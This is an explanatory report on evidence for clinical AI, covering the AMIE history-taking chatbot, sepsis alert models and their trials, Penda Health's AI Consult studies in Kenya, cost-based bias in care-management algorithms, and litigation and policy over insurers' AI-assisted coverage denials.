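Doctors read the transcript or summary before at least 44 of the 98 visits. They completed surveys on 60 visits, and for 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to look. It is not known whether they looked before the other 38. The system was separate from the clinic's electronic records, so staff had to email the transcripts, and some doctors complained that these arrived outside the time they set aside to prepare.

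Transcripts of patients' conversations with AI protect patients only if someone reads them. A patient who tells AMIE about chest tightness may assume that her doctor now knows and leave it out of the consultation, even though the doctor has not opened the file. A clinic that uses such a system should tell patients to repeat anything that worries them to the doctor, at least until it can show that its doctors read every transcript.

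Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that when doctors read the chatbot's summaries, they found them helpful for 33 of the 44 visits and thought the summaries might have changed what they did in 25. In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Only one survey response called the preparation somewhat harmful.

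The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), gives the most hopeful reading of the study. The study supports that reading only weakly, because every patient used AMIE. Live Well News points out in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) that Alphabet, which owns Google, paid for the study, and that it took place at a single hospital without a control group. Many of the researchers work for Google, and Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders at the hospital, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. Patients and doctors who volunteer for a study of AI may also like it more than others would. Even so, fewer than half the patients felt that the system would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

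In 2026, Tao and colleagues published a controlled trial in *Nature Medicine* of chatbots that prepare patients to see specialists. Basu comments on the trial in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Brodeur and colleagues cite research as evidence that chatbots taking a patient's history before a specialist visit make consultations more efficient and care seem better coordinated. These benefits matter in a crowded clinic, but a more efficient consultation can still end in the wrong diagnosis, so trials of these chatbots should also count missed illnesses and unnecessary tests.

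### Who should watch the conversation?

In the AMIE study, a physician sat through every conversation, and a different clinician then saw the patient. Few clinics could spare the staff for this, and if AMIE needs this much supervision, it adds to the work of a clinic that is short of doctors. Before clinics drop the supervision, another study would have to show that AMIE is safe without it, because a supervisor was always present in this one.

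A cheaper arrangement is to put a human "on the loop", reviewing the AI's replies after patients receive them. The health insurer Alan Health has a chatbot called Mo that answers patients immediately, and a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct advice about a rash, but it could be too late for someone having a stroke.

Google has also tested a version of AMIE that takes the history but gives its diagnoses and treatment plan only to a supervising doctor. In simulated consultations, it gave that doctor better information than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did. It would also have spared the patient who worried about lymphoma. But patients would lose much of what they want from a chatbot, because someone who asks about her fever at night would have to wait for a doctor to reply. That wait may be acceptable for a patient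 with an appointment the next day. A chatbot that withheld its opinion from Ruth would need a fast way to warn her if she were in danger.

### Telling the doctor what the chatbot said

Most patients who use AI have no such link, and few tell their doctor that they use it. *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) describes how doctors at the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, two large American hospital systems, are adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from a chatbot.

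Patients can benefit from telling their doctor about a chatbot's answer, even when it was wrong. If a chatbot diagnosed a patient's headache as a migraine, the doctor can explain why he agrees or disagrees, and find out whether she has put off treatment or taken something on the chatbot's advice. A patient who doesn't mention the answer may go home still believing it. Some patients fear that their doctor will feel insulted, so doctors will learn more by routinely asking whether patients have looked anything up than by waiting for them to mention it.

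The order in which the patient tells the doctor things also matters. Some of the AMIE supervisors worried that doctors would anchor on the AI's suggestions, settling on them too early. A patient who begins with "ChatGPT thinks I have lupus" makes this more likely, or may lead the doctor to spend the visit arguing against lupus. She would do better to describe her symptoms first and let the doctor form a view before she mentions the chatbot's suggestion. If she has the chatbot conversation on her phone, her own messages may be more useful to the doctor than the chatbot's answers, because they record how she felt at the time.

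If Ruth had asked the chatbot the same question three times in ten minutes, her messages would have given the doctor timestamped evidence of her confusion the night before, which no blood test would show.

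## Do patients do better when the health system's AI checks every case?

Health-system AI often speeds up treatment and improves clinicians' notes. There is much less evidence that it helps patients live longer or recover more often. A risk score helps only if somebody reads it and treats the patient differently, and much of its possible benefit can be lost before that happens.

### From a record to a treatment

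A sepsis model helps a patient only if five things go right:

1. **The record contains the data.** Epic recommends disregarding its newer model's scores from a patient's first hour if she has no blood count yet, because they vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, according to Wong and colleagues, so the model could give no reliable warning about them.
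2. **The score is high enough.** A septic patient whose score stays below the threshold triggers no alert.
3. **The alert reaches someone who can help.** A message on a screen that nobody is watching is useless.
4. **That person acts on it.** In two emergency departments that used a model named COMPOSER, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered the alert by saying that she would notify the doctor immediately. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report this in a review of AI that clinicians used during live care.
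5. **Acting makes a difference.** Ruth's emergency doctor had sepsis on her list and ordered tests before Ruth reached the ward. A correct alert about Ruth an hour later would have told the staff nothing new.

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 inpatients are developing sepsis, and its model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Its PPV is 16 out of 114, or 14%. The table shows this setting between two others the hospital might choose.

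| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sepsis patients flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 12 false alarms for each extra sepsis patient flagged, and lowering it from middle to low adds 49. The last few patients are hard to flag without many false alarms because their scores look much like everyone else's.

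Suppose that six of the 16 correct alerts at the middle threshold are for patients whom doctors are already treating. Nurses pass on the alerts for eight of the other ten patients, and six of those eight get treated sooner as a result. If earlier treatment cuts these six patients' risk of death from 20% to 17%, the model would prevent 0.18 deaths per 1,000 inpatients, or about one per 5,600. Staff would deal with more than 600 alerts for each death prevented.

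The benefit of having the health system's AI check every case is hard to measure. In an invented example, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year would save about seven lives. That benefit is worthwhile, but a trial with a few thousand patients would almost certainly miss it.

### Epic's two sepsis models

When outside researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted, it missed two out of three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), according to Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. About seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%).

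One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on them is partly detecting that suspicion. This can make the model look accurate on old records, but it gives doctors little new information when they treat patients.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's rebuilt sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They excluded visits in which the patient already had sepsis before the model produced a usable score. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

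The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new model scored higher at every site.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Visits with sepsis | PPV at 60% sensitivity | Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
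| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the best area under the curve but a lower PPV than Oregon or Emory. Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth, which lowers PPV but does not affect the area under the curve. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise an area under the curve of 0.92 for a model whose flags are wrong four times out of five.

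A model can also perform worse at a new hospital. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose area under the curve was 0.86 where it was developed and 0.76 elsewhere. Epic's new model may do worse at hospitals that skip the local tuning that all four health systems carried out.

The 60% sensitivity is also somewhat inflated, because it excludes patients who had sepsis before the model had a usable score. Including them would lower Michigan's figure to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would count as not having it, even though an alert could have helped her most.

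More encouragingly, the new model often flagged sepsis before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median lead over the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can reveal poor circulation) ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Seven extra hours could save a life if somebody uses them, but the study was not designed to measure patients' outcomes, and it is unknown whether anybody did.

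### How many alerts can a ward handle?

The results look worse in the last column of the table, which counts alerts rather than patients. With a new score every 15 minutes, one patient without sepsis can set off repeated alerts. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to manage or silence between 21 and 35 alerts. If they also count sepsis that begins later in the stay, the figure falls to between four and eight.

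Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a while. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour pause after each alert would greatly reduce the total. But the remaining alerts would be no more accurate, and the nurse would still have to work out which ones mattered.

Low accuracy is tolerable if alerts are rare. Only about one in five of COMPOSER's alerts was correct (a PPV of 20.1%), which is no better than Epic's new model at most of the four sites, but each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. At that rate, a nurse would get about one correct alert and four false ones every three months. COMPOSER sends fewer alerts partly because it labels doubtful cases as indeterminate instead of alerting the nurse.

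Alerts can also go to staff outside the ward. In a programme at 19 American hospitals, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the hourly risk scores and contacted a hospital's rapid response team only if they were worried. Ward nurses had fewer interruptions, but the health system had to pay for the remote team. The hospital decides whether to accept more interruptions or pay for remote staff, and it may have aims besides catching sepsis early.

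### Did fewer patients die?

Taj and colleagues found nine studies that compared care with and without this kind of AI. Four reported lower mortality, but only one of the four was a randomised trial.

The best known of the other three concerns TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. A clinician had to confirm each alert. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality than the rest (3.3 percentage points), after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

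All 6,877 patients in this study had an alert, so it compared quick responses with slow ones rather than alerts with no alerts. Doctors may also respond more quickly to patients who were going to do better anyway. The design therefore doesn't support Hadweh and colleagues' view of the study as rare evidence that an AI alert can improve patients' outcomes.

Suppose a system like TREWS had no effect. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 600 have textbook sepsis and a 12% risk of dying. The other 400 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 480 of the textbook cases but only 160 of the confusing ones, which take longer to work out. Mortality will be 14.0% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.3% among the others, again a gap of 3.3 points, even though the alert had no effect.

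The TREWS researchers adjusted for recorded differences, which should reduce this problem. But a record does not show how puzzling a patient looked to her doctor or how busy the doctor was. The study could also have underestimated the benefit, if doctors responded fastest to the sickest patients. Either way, it could not show what mortality would have been without TREWS.

In the COMPOSER study, researchers instead used data from before the launch to estimate how many sepsis patients would have died without the system, then compared that estimate with actual deaths. Among 6,217 patients, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed more of the recommended steps in sepsis care. But the study had no comparison hospital without COMPOSER, so some or all of the fall in deaths could have had other causes. Staffing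 could have improved in the same months, or staff could have paid more attention to sepsis because they were hearing more about it, as often happens when a hospital introduces a sepsis alert.

The study of the 19-hospital programme has a better design because the hospitals started at different times. Researchers could compare patients whose scores passed the threshold at hospitals where remote nurses were watching with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. But the launch order was not random, and the hospitals that started first may have had better rapid response teams.

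### What the randomised trials add

Randomisation removes most of these doubts, and several trials have tested alerts this way. In an American emergency department, an alert to clinicians together with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Among the 598 patients with sepsis, those whose staff had the alert also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1, against 22.5 for the others). The result is promising, but it comes from one hospital. Much of the improvement may be due to the message to the pharmacist, who could prepare the drug while the doctor was still deciding.

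A trial of 574 patients in Thailand compared a machine-learning alert with an older rule-based one. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so most patients probably noticed no difference.

The only randomised trial to report lower mortality covered 15,965 patients in Taiwan and tested software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The software estimated each patient's risk of dying soon and warned the responsible doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference appeared mainly among patients the software rated high-risk, whose risk of death was 31% lower in the AI group.

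Taj and colleagues count this concentration in one subgroup as a reason for caution. It could equally be a reason for confidence, since doctors received warnings about those patients and any benefit should appear among them. But this is one trial in one country. Another Taiwanese trial used ECG software to find patients whose hearts pumped weakly. More of them were found (1.5% of patients against 1.1%), but 30-day mortality did not change. The two programs were designed to detect different things, so the second result does not refute the first, but it shows that finding more disease does not necessarily save lives within a month.

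### An AI that reads every note

A sepsis model checks for one condition, but Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried using an LLM to check almost everything its clinicians write. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who often has no senior colleague to ask.

In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult as a button that clinicians could click to ask an LLM for feedback. Clinicians controlled when to use it, and did so in about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing the patient's complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can follow the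 advice or ignore it.

Penda set this threshold with written instructions and examples rather than a number. It told the model to show red if vital signs were missing. In early tests, the model also showed red for gaps in the patient's history more often than clinicians could have handled, so Penda relaxed that rule.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the AI tool seems to have worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert.

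### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda had given the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

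These gains depended on persuading clinicians to pay attention to the alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red warning unresolved in almost as many visits as those who could not, with both groups between 35% and 40%. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 16% in the main period. The software also improved slightly over this time, mainly in speed, but much of the difference seems to have come from management.

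Two patients died during the study after AI warnings that their clinicians could not see or may not have seen. One, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician without AI Consult. The software was running in the background and produced several red alerts, but nobody at the clinic could see them. The other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool. It recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the clinician may never have seen this advice because red alerts did not always display properly early in the rollout. The reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable, though nobody can know whether either patient would have lived if the clinician had seen the warnings.

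Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be a welcome contrast to the loss of skill researchers suspected among Polish endoscopists. But notes in the AI group grew longer during the study, and the drop could also mean that clinicians had learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

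The same doubt applies to the error counts, because the raters saw only the notes. A clinician who examines a child properly but writes little may appear to have made a mistake. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained a diagnostic error, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its co-authors and selected the raters, although the raters knew nothing about the study's purpose.

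In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered the call.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues set out to measure what happened to patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients after three days and again after 14.

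The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). Because failures were rare, this is equivalent to about 23% fewer failures. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not establish any effect.

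Treatment failed for eight more patients in the AI group than in the comparison group. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and a reader would naturally take this to mean that the AI group had fewer failures.

### How both figures can be right

The two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, clinicians with AI saw 90 and those without it saw 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, comparing the totals is unfair to whichever group saw more of its patients there.

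An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients do a quarter better with AI in each clinic, but worse when the clinics are combined, because most of the AI group's patients went to Clinic A, where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox and adjust for it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

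Something like this probably happened in Kenya, although confirming it would require the failure rates for each clinic and group. The adjusted figure is the better one to use, because adjustment for clinic and clinician was part of the main analysis and the patients were plainly spread unevenly. But it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 treatment failures across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but these are not 14 independent successes, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

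The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. This is fairly good evidence that AI Consult does not make treatment failure much more common, but it is not enough to tell whether the tool has a useful benefit or none.

### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer failures

The trial also found better notes in the AI group. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of their rating the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher in that group. The result for treatment plans was similar. It seems odd that patients got better diagnoses and plans but did not recover more often.

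The main reason is probably that errors in primary care rarely lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The 2025 study's figures imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of the trial's patients. Many of those in the trial had infections that clear up regardless of what the clinician diagnoses or prescribes.

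Suppose AI prevents 55 diagnostic errors in 1,000 visits, as the earlier study suggests, and one in 50 such errors would have caused treatment to fail. Then it prevents about one treatment failure per 1,000 visits, reducing failures from 20 to 19. In a trial of this size, that would mean roughly 94 failures in one group and 89 in the other, and chance could easily produce a larger gap. The researchers planned a trial big enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but a reduction that large was a very optimistic expectation for a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

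Some benefits would also appear too late for the trial to measure. The boy with the heart defect might have seemed fine two weeks after going home with a diagnosis of a cold, and the trial would then have recorded no failure. High blood pressure takes years to cause a stroke. But if AI Consult were preventing this kind of delayed harm, clinicians who used it should have found more high blood pressure. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no better at choosing antibiotics for patients with fever.

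These results suggest that the notes may have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions straight into the record, so a physician who later read it would see a fuller plan even if the patient had not received one. The trial's measures of prescribing and diagnosis, which are harder to improve by writing more, barely changed.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought 72% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Automation bias was evidently not the main problem. Penda could make clinicians comply more often, but they would then also follow more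 of the bad alerts.

The outcome measure may make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought help outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had not. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. If a clinician follows AI Consult's advice and refuses to prescribe one, the patient may come back three days later with the same cough, and the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure.

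Improvement was also hard to show in Penda's clinics because they already had regular audits and feedback, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. That is plausible, but such clinics may lack the electronic records and the coaching that made clinicians use the tool.

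AI Consult is cheap enough that even a small benefit would justify it. The model cost about four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building the software and training staff. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, though this comes from an analysis that the researchers added after the trial.

### Getting a clearer answer

A trial with 139,000 patients is large, but hospitals already introduce AI on that scale without learning whether it helps. The four American health systems that switched sepsis models treated far more patients than that, but each changed its alerts for everyone, leaving no group at the same site on the old alerts for comparison.

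A health system that plans to introduce a model could choose at random which hospitals or wards get it first. For six months or a year, it could compare deaths and complications in places with the model and places still waiting for it, using data it already collects. Health systems too small to get clear results alone could pool their data. Every hospital or ward would eventually get the model, unless the comparison showed that it wasn't worth having.

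## Whose aims does a health system's AI serve?

A hospital or insurer that uses AI to assess its patients decides what the software predicts, how high a score must be to prompt action, and what happens to patients who reach that score. Each decision can favour some patients over others, or put the organisation's budget ahead of patients' interests.

Suppose Ruth recovers and goes home. Her hospital has enough nurses to visit 50 discharged patients a month, and it wants a model to choose them. The model could predict who will cost the most next year, who will be sickest, or who would benefit most from the visits. These lists would only partly overlap. A dying man may be the sickest patient and gain little from visits meant to prevent relapses, while Ruth, who lives alone and gets confused when she has a fever, might gain a lot. The hospital must also choose the threshold for a visit. If it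 lowers the threshold so that 100 patients qualify, each gets half as much of the nurses' time. Accuracy figures can't determine either choice, because a model could predict cost perfectly and still miss the patients who would benefit most.

### When cost stands in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much the choice of target can matter. It examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary care visits. The paper did not name the model's maker, which Senator Ron Wyden (2024) later identified as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

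The model gave every patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the programme automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's input.

The designers had trained the model to predict each patient's future health care costs, a reasonable shortcut since sick people usually cost more to treat. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are widely available and need no cleaning.

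But spending also depends on whether a sick person gets care. Two people might have equally bad diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't take time off work, sees nobody and costs $3,000. A model that accurately predicts cost will rank the first far above the second.

Black patients in the United States tend to receive less care than white patients who are equally ill, so those with the same predicted costs were usually sicker. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*

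The researchers then simulated who would have qualified if Black and white patients had to be equally ill. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured need by the number of chronic illnesses, which is only one possible measure.

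Two obvious checks would have missed the bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the model flagged, so a hospital that compared only those shares might have thought they were well represented. Testing the model's accuracy by race would also have found no problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill patients were.

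### What has changed since 2019

The maker confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new prediction target. A version that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic illnesses removed 84% of the bias according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic centre. The maker's check largely resolves that concern for this product, but not for others.

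Progress elsewhere has been slower. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his group had studied were still in use. He added that predicting cost also disadvantages poor patients, rural patients and anyone else who gets less care than they need.

Cost is still a target in newer projects. The University of California, Los Angeles designed a trial that selects the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs each month and offers a randomly chosen half of them extra support, according to MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*. The others wait ten months unless their doctor asks for them to start sooner. The trial will measure days alive and out of hospital as well as spending, so it could show whether the support helps the people chosen, but not whether sicker people with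 lower predicted costs would have gained more, because they never enter the trial.

The US government responded in 2024 with a rule that bars health organisations receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools. The rule excludes tools for billing and scheduling, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and the US health department says it will keep enforcing the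 protections on race, age and disability.

### Offering care, rationing it and refusing to pay

An institution can use the same prediction for quite different purposes. Suppose a model predicts that Ruth will need a long and expensive recovery.

| Purpose | What the institution does | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Offering care | Sends a nurse to her home | Mostly the institution, if she didn't need the visit |
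| Rationing care | Ranks her against others for a limited number of places | The patient who just misses a place |
| Refusing payment | Stops paying once she passes the predicted length of stay | Ruth, who must appeal, pay or go home |

Some evidence suggests that offering care can lower spending. *On the impact of predictive analytics driven disease management interventions* (2022) reports that when an insurer used predictions to choose which people with heart failure to contact, its medical spending fell more than with conventional outreach. A randomised evaluation, *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022), also found lower medical costs among low-income patients who received intensive support. Lower spending reflects a benefit to patients only if they stayed out of hospital because they were well.

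The danger in using a score to ration care is that it may work differently for different groups. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an academic organisation warned that SOFA, a score of organ failure, misjudges the risk of death for Black and white patients in a way that would probably divert resources from Black patients. In the same paper, an insurer said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, from managing patients' care to marketing.

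The most bitter disputes are over insurers' refusal to pay. Insurers use the tools in these disputes to assess whether a plan will pay for care, not to diagnose patients. But a correct diagnosis may do a patient little good if her insurer won't pay for the treatment.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, which ran his Medicare Advantage plan (private insurance that the US government funds for older people), paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry.

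The case concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on these predictions to cut off care, knowing that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The newsletter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, employees had little freedom to disagree with the software, even if they officially made the decision.

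No court has found that anyone was wrongly denied care because of nH Predict. In February 2025 a judge let the breach of contract claims proceed, which means only that the plaintiffs may try to prove them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how the tool was built, whether it was meant to replace doctors, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. By late 2026 the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected. UnitedHealth is contesting the suit. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna over a different system.

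The 90% figure is the share of appeals that succeed, although posts on social media have wrongly called it the AI's error rate. If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials, 180 of the 200 appeals succeed and nobody reviews the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be much lower than 90%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

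The 0.2% figure is also an allegation, and broader figures differ. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denied requests and won more than 80% of those appeals. Federal investigators found that plans reversed about 95% of appealed denials for stays in skilled nursing facilities, and 97% when naviHealth had processed the request. The small gap between these rates suggests that the problem extends well beyond one algorithm. Any insurer can save money by denying requests that it would have to approve on appeal, as long as few patients appeal.

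Medicare's rules for 2024 required a medical professional to review coverage decisions in these plans. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told senators that insurers still needed clearer instructions on what counts as proper use of an algorithm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, would be a more informative check.

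### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI to review requests for services such as spinal injections for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

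Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that the contractors receive a share of what Medicare calls "averted expenditures". If that share were 10%, a contractor would earn $100 by rejecting a $1,000 injection and nothing by approving it. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that, to counter this incentive, Medicare says it will penalise contractors for inappropriate decisions or high rates of appeal. Emergencies are exempt, and only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment.

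The government has good reason to suspect waste. Traditional Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Harder-to-treat wounds are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

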